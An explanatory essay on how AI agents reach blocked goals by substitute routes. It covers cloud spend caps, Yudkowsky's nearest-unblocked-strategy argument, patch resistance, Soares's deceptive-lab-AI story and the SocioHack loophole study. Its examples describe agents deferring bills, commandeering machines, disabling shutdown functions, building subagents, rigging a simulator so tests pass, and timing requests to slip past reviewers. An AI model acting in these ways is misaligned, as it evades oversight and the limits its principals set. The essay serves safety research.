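# Closing substitute routes when limiting what AI agents do and use

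## What a substitute route is

A substitute route is another way for an AI agent to reach its goal after a rule has closed the way it would otherwise have taken. An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as a compound system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button for its user. The agent acts through programs called tools. People who deploy agents often restrict them by capping what they spend, withholding certain tools or forbidding certain actions. Such a rule removes one means of reaching the goal, but the agent still pursues the goal. It sometimes finds another way that suits everybody, but sometimes finds one that does exactly the damage the rule's author wanted to avoid.

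Take an office with 10,000 paper forms, which gives an agent the job of having them transcribed by Friday. The agent may not spend more than $500 on cloud computing, meaning computers and software that a company such as Google or Amazon rents out over the internet. The obvious plan is to send scans of the forms to a commercial text-recognition service, but for this many forms the service would charge $800. (These prices, like every figure in the example, are imaginary.)

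### Routes, scores and limits

The agent's *objective* is what it acts to bring about, in this case the finished transcription, and a *route* is a plan or sequence of actions that leads there. Researchers compare routes using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and reward. The *state*, s, is how things stand at a given moment, such as Wednesday noon with all the forms still to do and nothing spent. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do next. Each action leads, with some probability, to a new state and brings a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can.

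Suppose the finished job is worth 1,000 points, anything less is worth nothing, and the commercial service finishes on time in 98 cases out of 100. Choosing the service then has a Q-value of 980. Using another team's machines might have 960, hiring typists 930, and waiting until Monday 0. (An agent that runs on a language model does not normally work out such a table. For an agent of that kind, Q-values are an observer's way of describing which options serve its goal well.)

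The office can impose its cap as a *constraint*, a limit that the agent may not exceed whatever the gain. That rules out the 980 option, so the agent takes the one at 960. Or the office can impose a *penalty*, an amount subtracted from the agent's score when it does something unwanted. At one point for each dollar over the cap, the service's score drops by 300 points to 680. An agent with no other way to finish would still overspend, because 680 is more than 0. But this agent can use the other team's machines and score 960, so it does. Under either form, the agent scores 20 points less than it would without the cap, and the other team loses the use of its machines.

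The choice between the two forms still matters. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because there may be no penalty that reproduces the limit. In their example, the task is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε, which lies between 0 and 1. The solution has sin(x) = ε. Suppose the limit is replaced with a penalty, so that the task is to minimise cos(x) + c × sin(x). For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and over the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin(x) is 0. No value of c gives sin(x) = ε, because both functions are concave on this range and a fixed c therefore pushes the minimum to one end or the other. With convex functions a correct penalty does exist, under mild conditions, but somebody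 has to find it. In a concave case like this one, a low penalty would lead the office's agent to ignore the cap, and a high one would lead it to avoid the cloud altogether.

Constraints also need careful definition. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety limits, uses a standard formal version: the agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a threshold, d. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, so an agent that spends nothing nine times in ten and $5,000 the tenth time has an expected cost of $500, and passes if d is at least $500. The designer also chooses what counts as a cost. If the cost function counts only dollars paid to cloud companies this week, then typists, borrowed machines and next month's invoices all count as zero.

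### Two tests

A different route is a *substitute* for the blocked one if it serves the agent's goal about as well, which in the notation above means that its Q-value falls only a little short. Whether it also causes the harm that the rule's author wanted to prevent is a separate question. A substitute that does is a *harmful substitute*. The answers can combine in four ways. If the office set its cap to save money, they look like this:

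| | Costs the office the money anyway | Saves the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Finishes the forms by Friday** | Harmful substitute: hire typists for $900 | Harmless substitute: run free text-recognition software overnight on the office's own computers |
| **Does not finish them** | Buy a $900 program that turns out not to read handwriting | Transcribe as many forms as $500 will cover, and report the rest undone |

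Whoever sets the cap hopes the agent will use the free software. The agent has no reason to buy the useless program, though it may do so by mistake, and a half-finished job is disappointing but safe. The aim is therefore to close only the harmful substitutes, which is harder than closing all of them.

Developers do want agents to look for other routes. *CostBench* (2025), a test of how well tool-using agents plan for low cost, blocks tools mid-task. The correct response is to finish by the cheapest path the remaining tools allow, so an agent that simply stopped would fail. A limit can also push people to a better substitute. In Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, an executive at the marketing agency Roast says that a limit on staff use of AI had stopped some of them from relying on it for repetitive tasks that ordinary software might do better.

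Harmful substitutes have a long record outside computing, and toxicologists call the problem "regrettable substitution". *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* recounts that in the late 1990s firms increasingly replaced solvents that were known or suspected carcinogens with 1-bromopropane. It did the same job, but within months there were reports of severe nerve damage among workers. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* explains that companies have often preferred to swap one chemical for another because redesigning the product or process is more complex and may cost more, and that the swap tends to bring in a similar hazard. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the replacement solvent is the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most like the forbidden one that the rule does not cover. Assessors of chemicals now apply the same two tests,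 examining technical feasibility and hazard separately.

Neither test is as clear-cut as the table suggests. "About as well" is a matter of degree, and an agent with no good options left may take a poor one if it is better than giving up. The harm test is even less clear-cut, because its answer depends on why the rule exists.

### The same cap for different reasons

Besides using the free software, the office's agent can pay people to type, run the job on another team's machines, sign up for free trial accounts with several cloud companies, or still use the commercial service on an account that is billed next month. Whether each of these substitutes is harmful depends on what the office was worried about.

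| Substitute | Cap meant to save money | Cap meant to keep the forms confidential | Cap meant to limit the computing power the agent commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human labour | Harmful if the typists cost as much as the service | Harmful with outside typists, harmless with staff who may see the forms | Harmless |
| Another team's machines | Harmless if they stood idle, harmful if that team must now rent others | Harmless if that team may see the forms | Harmful |
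| Free trial accounts | Harmless while they stay free | Harmful: the forms go to outside companies | Harmful |
| Bills that fall due later | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

No route is harmless in all three columns, and only the deferred bill is harmful in all of them. The instruction "spend no more than $500 on cloud computing" is worded the same in each column, so an agent that has only the instruction cannot tell which column applies.

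"Harmless" also has a narrow meaning in the table: the substitute avoids the particular harm the cap was meant to prevent. Opening trial accounts under different names may save the office money and break the cloud companies' terms, and taking over another team's machines without asking is wrong whatever it does to the budget. Such damage is deliberately left out of the definition, since otherwise every bad act by an agent would count as a failure of this one rule, but someone still has to address it.

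### How a rule lets the harm through

A harmful substitute may get past a rule because the rule targets the wrong thing, defines the right thing too narrowly, or relies on a poor measure of it.

If the office cared about confidentiality, counting dollars was wrong from the start, and adjusting the sum would not help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general problem in terms of a proxy, a score that developers can compute and that stands in for what they want. The proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced such a failure in a traffic simulator, where an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small models learned to merge, which slowed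 the other cars slightly. Larger models held their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the cars on the ramp were not moving.

A rule can also limit the right thing but cover too little of it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets. Company budgets for AI have the same gap. Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI* reports that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each of certain AI coding tools, so someone with three of them could spend $4,500 a month without breaking the rule. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) talked to more than 50 business customers for *Was Widespread TokenMaxxing Ever Really Here?* and found employees turning to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant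 that their firms pay for by subscription, to stretch their allowance of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies meter use). IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) reports that they do so because Copilot use does not count against the separate token budget. If the subscription is a flat fee that the firm pays anyway, this substitute is harmless and arguably saves money.

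The transcription agent could meet a cap of this sort in a real cloud account. In July 2026 Google introduced spend caps that halt paid use when a monthly sum runs out. Each cap applies to one service within one project (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). There is good reason for this narrow scope, since one runaway job should not shut down everything else a customer runs, but it leaves gaps. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, other projects and services carry on as normal, subscriptions fall outside the cap, and a cap that has taken effect lifts automatically at the start of the next month. An agent with permission to open a second project could continue there. If Friday is the 2nd, a new month's allowance starts the day before, so the agent has two months' allowances to use.

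Bad measurement is a different fault, in which the rule covers all of the right quantity but the figure is wrong or late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates the data in its budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before any notice goes out. An agent that rents several hundred machines for one afternoon could finish the forms before the figure is updated. Google's caps on AI services act within minutes, according to Nambi, but requests already under way run to completion, and the customer pays for any overshoot. A cap can also take effect too early. To get a faster reading, Google Cloud estimates spending at list price and ignores discounts, so a customer with a large discount hits the cap before spending that amount and loses a route that would have done no harm.

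Pan and colleagues also list the wrong concept and restricted scope as faults in rewards, but in place of bad measurement they have misweighting, where the reward contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Misweighting is mainly a fault of penalties, as when the office charges too little for overspending. The researchers report that the true reward fell in three of the four cases with a wrong concept, in the one case of restricted scope, and in one of the four cases of misweighting. Nine simulated cases are too few to settle anything, but they hint that the size of a penalty may matter less than what is penalized.

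All of this assumes that an agent keeps to the letter of its rules, and some agents do not. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave language-model agents clear rules and then made them hard or impossible to follow, such as by banning flights when only a flight would meet the deadline. They report that agents gave up safety rules in order to finish, and that the more capable reasoners produced justifications for doing so. They distinguish this from exploiting a badly written objective, because the rules were well specified and the agents recognised them. The office's agent would break its cap by spending $800 this week, but it could take over another team's machines without breaking the cap. A tight budget can lead to either, but better wording helps only with the takeover.

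There are four main remedies for harmful substitutes. The rule's author can limit the quantity that matters, such as the office's total spending on the job from every account, so that the agent gains nothing by moving the cost elsewhere. The author can also limit the agent's effects and authority instead of its tools. This is in the spirit of a principle of fiduciary law that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, that people may not use delegated power for every purpose it would allow. A designer can penalise impact by any route. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews versions of this approach, the simplest of which takes points off for every difference between the world as the agent leaves it and the world as it would otherwise have been. Or the designer can teach the agent what the rule is for, so that the agent can judge whether a route nobody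 foresaw would do the harm in question.

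## Why blocking one route leads to a similar one

The cap on cloud spending blocked the office agent's best route, but another route scored only 20 points less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that designers should expect this whenever they forbid an AI's bad behaviours one at a time. He makes this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend).

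Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness, which its programmers define as a certain kind of brain state. At first the AI tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it learns more, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers catch the plan and deduct 100 points for administering heroin, so the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it plans to research a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it. The programmers block both options with a broader patch, and the AI plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. When they penalise persuading people to take drugs, it returns to helping landladies, and the problem seems solved. Later, the AI becomes capable enough to stop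 anyone editing its goals, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

The story assumes conditions that favor the programmers. They see each drug plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI lets them change its goals until the last step. The patches still fail because each one forbids one way of producing drugged bliss but leaves the AI's reason for producing it unchanged.

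### What the argument assumes

Yudkowsky's argument has three premises. First, the AI searches for whatever scores well, so when a patch blocks one option, the search can find a similar one that scores well for the same reason. Second, the options are too many and too varied for anyone to list all the relevant ones that resemble the blocked option. Third, the designers cannot state exactly what they value. If they could, they could make that the goal and would need no patches.

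Noughts and crosses shows what happens when the options are few. Suppose a designer forbids a program to play in the centre. The board has nine squares, so the designer can check the other eight, and none of them works strategically like the centre. The ban therefore leaves no near neighbour. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define checkmate exactly. A chess program can search as hard as it likes without anyone having to keep patching its idea of good play, because it is searching for the same thing its designers want. (A very poor chess program might be different. If it kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some odd reason, Yudkowsky says, a ban might well lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge.)

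Most work that people give to agents is less tidy than either game. "Poisonous" is a single word in English, but the molecules that would poison a person have no short chemical description. Yudkowsky thinks an instruction such as "do this, but not in some weird and worthless way" has the same problem. It sounds simple to people because they already know what counts as worthless, but an AI would need all of that knowledge to follow it. He doubts that labelled examples would convey enough, though another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, has proposed that an AI might learn the purpose of its patches from the patches themselves.

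The office meets these premises only in part. If the cap is there to save money, an accountant could say fairly exactly what to limit, because total spending is one number. Confidentiality is harder to specify. The number of options depends on what the agent may do. An agent that can only run one text-recognition program has few routes, while one with a web browser and an email account has too many to list. Yudkowsky concludes that AIs should work within a narrow set of permitted strategies rather than all conceivable strategies minus a list of bad ones. This helps only if each permitted item is narrow too, since an agent that may send any email can ask a person to do almost anything.

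### The argument in symbols

Let R be the set of routes open to the agent, and let U(r) be the score it gives to route r, like the Q-values in the office example. Before any patch, the agent takes

X = argmax U(r), for r in R

where "argmax" means the option with the highest score. The designers dislike X and add a patch, P(r), which is a large number for every route that fits their description of X and zero for every other route. The agent now takes

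X′ = argmax [U(r) − P(r)], for r in R

X′ often resembles X, though the formula doesn't require it, because routes similar to X tend to share whatever made X score well. In the office, the route most like the commercial service is the same service on an account that bills next month. The software and speed are the same, so this route also scores 980, and an agent that knew of it would prefer it to the other team's machines, which score 960.

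A patch has to cover only the harmful routes that score higher than the best harmless one. Suppose the free text-recognition software scores 970. The rule must then cover the deferred bill, but it doesn't need to cover the typists, at 930, because the agent would never choose them over the free software. The office could also improve the harmless option. If the free software scored 985, the agent would choose it over the commercial service even without a cap.

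Yudkowsky follows the process over several rounds. In round i, the agent has the scores Uᵢ and settles on Xᵢ. The designers add a patch Pᵢ, which changes the scores to Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ. The agent then settles on something acceptable, so a test run right after the patch would find nothing wrong. Later the agent learns of new options, so R grows and the highest score moves to Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ by just enough to escape Pᵢ.

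### Counting the gaps

Suppose the transcription agent can finish the forms equally well in 50 ways that run up costs. A rule covers each way with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it covers all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and on average it misses 2.5 of them.

How much harm the gaps do depends on how the agent chooses a route. An agent that picked one of the 50 at random would land in a gap 5% of the time. An agent that keeps looking until it finds a route the rule allows will use a gap whenever there is one, which is 92% of the time. A more careful rule helps, but the improvement may not last. If the rule covers each route with probability 0.998, the chance of covering all 50 rises to 90%. If the agent then learns of another 450 routes that the rule covers equally well, the chance of covering all 500 falls to 37%.

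Independence is a poor assumption, however, because a rule usually covers or misses similar routes together. The same 95% coverage of each route can give very different results:

| What the rule describes | Chance of covering all 50 routes | Average number of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Each route separately | 8% | 2.5 |
| Five families of ten similar routes, with each family wholly in or wholly out | 77% | 2.5 |
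| One feature that all 50 routes share | 95% | 2.5 |

The average number of gaps is the same in every row, so the three rules would work equally well against an agent that picked routes at random. But an agent that searches for gaps does as much damage with one as with 50, so a rule that fails completely once in 20 times is better than one that fails slightly almost every time.

In the office, all 50 routes cost money. A limit on the job's total cost, whichever account pays, covers them all if the office measures that cost properly. A rule that lists cloud companies has to get each company right and also account for the typists. But a rule can also be too general. "Use nothing that anybody else made" would cover all 50 routes but also forbid the free software. The right rule is based on a feature that the harmful routes share and the harmless ones lack.

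Arbital's *Correlated coverage* uses human reasoning as an example of how much one principle can cover. Natural selection produced brains that could work out who was plotting what, and those brains could also work out general relativity, because both tasks use the same basic way of learning from evidence.

### Patch resistance

Some problems may have no convenient shared feature for a rule to describe. Arbital's *Patch resistance* uses the term for problems where most simple fixes fail and the difficulty returns elsewhere, although a more complex solution may exist. According to the entry, most alleged cases have one of two sources.

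One proposed cause is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain steps help with almost any goal. For example, an AI is more likely to finish its task if nobody switches it off. Suppose its designers write a shutdown function into its code, and the AI deletes it. They deduct a million points for deleting or disabling the function, so the AI writes another function that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so the AI builds a subagent, a separate system that carries on the work while the AI is off. The designers can easily describe what they want, which is for the work to stop when they press the button. Their patches fail because the AI has a reason to get round them whatever its goal, with few exceptions.

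The other alleged source is the complexity of what people value. Suppose designers want an AI to make people happy and tell it to produce smiles. It proposes fixing people's lips in place with metal pins. They change the goal to the brain states that usually cause smiles, and it proposes heroin. They rule out artificial drugs, and it proposes a genetic modification that makes the body produce opiates. They explain that happiness should come from events that naturally cause it, and it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world. Each new goal is simpler than what the designers want, so the option that scores highest on it is unlikely to be one they would choose.

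These problems need different fixes. An AI with a fuller description of human values would still have a reason to avoid shutdown, and removing that reason would not teach it what is wrong with the pins.

Arbital compares patching with an episode from the history of AI. Both burglars and earthquakes set off burglar alarms. Programmers once tried to capture this in logical rules: an alarm implies a burglar, an earthquake implies an alarm, and an alarm together with an earthquake implies no burglar. These rules conflict, and because the programmers lacked the right structure, their attempts to reconcile them produced one special case after another. Causal models, which represent what causes what and with what probability, later handled all the cases compactly.

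Arbital is less hopeful about human values, because it says they have many independent parts and getting one right does not fix the others. It also warns that a design patched until it works at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. Both claims rest on reasoning and thought experiments, and they apply much better to a goal such as human happiness than to an office's cloud bill.

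### How much the designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much designers would have to tell an AI about what they value. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. The designers have a true reward, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent maximises a proxy reward that only approximates the true one, and it knows its environment well enough to find the policy that maximises the proxy.

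Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages occur because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. This reduces outages but creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

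Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two agents that act without guidance. The first follows a policy that reflects no knowledge of its environment or of people's wishes, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is highly capable and rearranges the world to maximise a goal unrelated to what people want. The researchers expect the second agent to do far worse. They set a safety threshold, T, between the two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic.

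Their first theorem states that, for the agent to perform at T or better, the proxy reward must contain at least

(1/p) × D(T, b)

bits of information about the true reward. Here b is roughly how well the capable agent does by maximising an unrelated goal (exactly, the average true reward plus half its standard deviation). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case it equals T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b)), which grows without limit as b approaches zero. In typical cases it rises with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

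The other quantity, p, is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome if it tries. The designers do not know in advance what will be possible, so they need fallbacks in case the first safe outcome cannot be achieved. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes they would have to supply.

Suppose T is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily provide. But for a coding agent, an outcome is a whole record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of them.

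But designers can pick out a safe outcome without describing it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long the full description is. The total becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or any particular outcome is extremely hard to reach. The theorem does not establish that either is true of real tasks.

The proof also assumes that what people value is statistically unrelated to what the agent can bring about, and that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This second assumption is too strong, since anyone who knows that heroin is a bad way to make people happy can guess that cocaine is too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove another version, in which outcomes fall into groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same value, but knowing one group's value doesn't help predict another's. The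 formula stays the same except that p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a given group, which could be much higher.

They doubt that it would be, because similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. If that were always so, and each policy led to one certain outcome, grouping would leave p unchanged. If instead each outcome's chance of being possible were one in a million and independent of the others, a group of a million outcomes would have a 63% chance of containing at least one possible outcome, and 1/p would fall from a million to less than two. As in the coverage calculation, the answer depends heavily on how many cases one piece of information can settle.

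Marklund and colleagues also prove a result about limiting capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The number λ measures how strongly the agent pursues the proxy reward. When λ is low, the agent stays close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies. When λ is high, it will do almost anything to increase that reward. However few bits the designers can supply, there is some proxy reward and some λ with which the agent does better than the uninformed policies, provided that the policies may differ in how well they really perform. Developers already apply similar limits when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. But the theorem gives no method for finding a suitable λ, and limiting an agent's capability also limits how useful it can be.

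These theorems concern an objective that the designers fix once, before the agent learns about its environment. The designers could do better by correcting the agent as it works or having it ask when it is unsure. Developers also commonly freeze a model after training, and a frozen model is not explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe.

### Whether agents look for gaps

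In the comments on Yudkowsky's entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called the concern basically sensible but took it as an argument against building the kind of AI Yudkowsky describes, which maximises an explicit goal and has ad hoc penalties for bad solutions. That approach looked "totally doomed" to him for many reasons besides this one, and he expected reasonable researchers to work on something else. He argued that if people want an AI to pursue something they cannot define, they have to build a system that does not maximise an explicit definition.

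Yudkowsky answered that he had trouble finding a point on which they disagreed. He suggested it might be whether advanced agents will maximise something over a rich set of options, which he thought they would. He guessed that Christiano would cite approval-directed agents, which choose the actions that an overseer would rate most highly, as a counterexample. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximise at some point, once somebody spelled out the design in more detail. He promised to edit the entry to make clear that the problem comes from maximising over a rich set of options when nobody can specify the values precisely.

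Each of them has turned out to be partly right. Agents now run on language models, and developers do not program an explicit definition of human happiness into them. But people do manage these agents with caps and bans, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current models sometimes exploit gaps despite instructions not to, even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning. A strict maximiser would do so whenever it benefited, so these models seem to search less single-mindedly than Yudkowsky's argument assumes. They still exploit gaps often enough to worry anyone who relies on a list of bans.

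Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, denies that a well-trained agent would look for gaps. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. The son has a reason to deceive her if she teaches him to care about how hard she thinks he is working, but not if she teaches him to care about hard work itself. Suppose he cares about hard work, and his friends start talking about a video game before class. He foresees that this will distract him in maths, so he walks off to discuss a homework problem. He chooses that plan from the few he has thought of, without searching every possible plan for the one he would rate most highly, which is the kind of search that turns up errors in a rating. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that values guide an agent's search rather than being its target, so they do not have to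 withstand a determined attempt to exploit them. An agent that can think about its own thinking would try to avoid plans that might fool it, because they would leave it with less of what it values.

If Turner is right, the office should worry less about the wording of its cap and more about whether the agent cares about the office's money. An agent that did would not put the bill off until next month, whatever the cap allowed. But the agent would have to be trained to have that value, and training can go wrong just as a rule can. If the office rewarded the agent whenever the monthly cloud invoice was low, the agent might come to care about low invoices instead of the office's money. It would then defer the bill because it wanted a low invoice, without looking for a loophole.

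Turner replies that an agent's values do not have to be perfect, and that a small error in them does less damage than a small error in a rating the agent is trying to maximise. That seems right if the agent cares slightly too little about money, but it does not help if the agent cares about invoices instead of money.

### Reaching a blocked result by permitted steps

An agent may also get round a prohibition without intending to. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI imagines an AI that designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, and any thought that leads towards deceiving its operators now shuts down. The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays. This happens because the operators stop to review them. The AI cannot think about that, but it can still treat the delay as a problem to solve. It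 finds that delays increase with the length and novelty of the instructions and seem to have something to do with the operators, but then its thoughts start breaking off.

A monitoring process in the AI detects the interruptions and applies a technique that has worked on other problems, translating the situation into an abstract network. Some points in the network represent operators, and the strength of the links represents how carefully they check. A brute-force search finds that the AI can get past its reviewers by waiting for a particular weekday and sending the long request after a dozen or so smaller ones. No single step looks deceptive. The AI's training against deception never covered reasoning about networks, and extending it to do so might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or plan routes.

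Soares argues that this happens because deceiving the operators really would help the AI achieve its goals. Training can stop the AI from thinking about this directly, but deception would still help, and a more capable AI has more ways to discover useful facts. The same could happen in the office with much simpler steps. An agent that never considers breaking its cap might compare suppliers' payment terms and choose the latest due date, as a good bookkeeper would, and so end up deferring the bill.

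Soares calls his story fanciful and does not expect real AIs to think this way. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, asked why the nearest strategy that training had failed to block would be an abstract network problem rather than something far more mundane. Soares thought the question was fair and did not claim to have fully answered it. But a more mundane strategy would still support his argument, and an agent would find it more easily.

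Soares describes two solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not serve, so that it could think freely about whether to deceive people and conclude that it should not. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its permitted thoughts in a way that leads to deception. Soares believes that people who expect simple training to work are relying on the second solution, and that to guarantee it they would need to understand the AI's thinking much better than they suppose. Turner has something closer to the first in mind. General reasoning would not lead such an AI to deceive, because it would gain nothing by deception.

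## What happens when loopholes are patched one at a time

As early as 1982, people were patching rules to close loopholes that a search program could exploit. In 1981, players of the science-fiction war game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, to pick a national champion. Each entrant designed a fleet on a budget of one trillion credits, following hundreds of pages of rules on armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist who had never played the game, entered a fleet he had designed with his program Eurisko and won easily.

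Lenat (1982) used Eurisko to study where heuristics, or rules of thumb, come from. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game and left it running each night to design fleets and simulate battles. Most human players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small guns. In the tournament's first battle it lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost 19 out of 20. The fleet also had a tiny unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found a use for such a ship during a simulated battle, when a lifeboat survived round after round even though the rest of its fleet had sunk.

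The organisers changed the rules significantly for 1982 and held back the final version until about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would have been too short for the program in its first year, but by 1982 Eurisko had heuristics general enough to work under the new rules, and it won again. In the usual retelling, it found that the rules let a fleet destroy its own ships, which meant nearly the same strategy still worked. Johnson does not mention this. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

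Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%. He had weeded out its mistakes each morning and encouraged its better ideas, so we can infer little about what Eurisko could have done alone. But the case does show why patching can fail to keep up with new loopholes. The organisers had to rewrite their rules by hand, while Lenat could rerun the search, starting from what Eurisko had already learned.

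### Turning each exploit into a patch

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated both finding loopholes and patching them. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations, such as American rules on share trading by company insiders, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The other 40 have planted loopholes. Of these, 20 are set in realistic institutions, and 20 are the same rule systems rewritten for invented worlds.

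Each round of the experiment has four steps:

1. A language model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, then writes a group of plans.
2. Plans that violate a patch get no reward. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the others into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and scores the results.
3. A plan that complies with the patches earns 0.5 points, or 1 point if it also beats the best score so far. It earns up to 1 more point for its rank within the group. Training then makes well-rewarded plans more likely.
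4. Each successful exploit becomes a new patch, written in plain language, which the first model sees in the next round.

The model was not instructed to find loopholes, but on the historical regulations, its plans matched 61.25% of the amendments that the researchers had removed (the recall). About nine in ten of the strategies it found exploited something that a real amendment had closed (a precision of 90.85%).

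Most of that recall did not depend on patching. When Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of plans from the model before training, all at once and without patches, recall was already 53.75%. Training under patches added 7.5 percentage points. An untrained model that was shown the growing list of patches reached only 42.81%. In the invented worlds, sampling from the untrained model did better than training (60.60% against 52.10%). The model may have read about many of the real regulations and their loopholes, which are public, but memory is a weaker explanation for its success in the invented worlds.

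The matching was also generous at times. One plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment. It included a real loophole, hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheaper flight to somewhere further on and gets off at the stopover. The plan's advice to take only hand luggage helps to exploit this. But the researchers also credit the plan with exploiting a gap in the auditing of fuel surcharges because it recommends comparing the surcharges, which any careful traveller might do. Gemini 3 Flash judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may give broad strategies too much credit.

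Their main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose weights anyone can download. Four other open-weight models recovered 46% to 52% of the amendments. The researchers did not test closed frontier models or agents that use tools, and they present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real-world damage.

### What the patches left open

Liu and colleagues extended the training on five historical regulations from 10 rounds to 100. Later plans often kept an earlier exploit but described it in terms that satisfied the new patches. According to the researchers, this happened because many patches banned the visible behaviour that had earned points but didn't change the mechanism that allowed it to earn them.

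Their case study of American drug patents suggests how this happens. A company that sells a branded drug profits as long as it keeps cheaper generic copies off the market. The first patch, like a law Congress passed in 2003, stopped the company from using repeated 30-month stays to delay a generic drug's approval. The next patches limited deals in which the company pays a rival to delay its generic version, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches limited the number of lawsuits per drug and the extra protection a company could gain by reformulating a drug. Bills before Congress would impose similar limits, but none had become law when the paper appeared.

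Each of these patches removes one way to delay competition, but the company still profits from delay. A limit on the total delay, however the company achieved it, would cover every method. Legislators might have good reasons to treat some delays differently, which is one reason real laws accumulate exceptions. Liu and colleagues caution that their method tends to produce an order similar to the historical one but does not guarantee it.

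Raising the penalties did not solve the problem either. The scoring rules for social media, for example, deduct 100 points if the platform suspends an account. Liu and colleagues multiplied all such deductions by factors from 0 to 20 across the historical regulations. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but overall recall stayed roughly the same, probably because a good loophole avoids the event that triggers the deduction, so the size of the deduction makes no difference.

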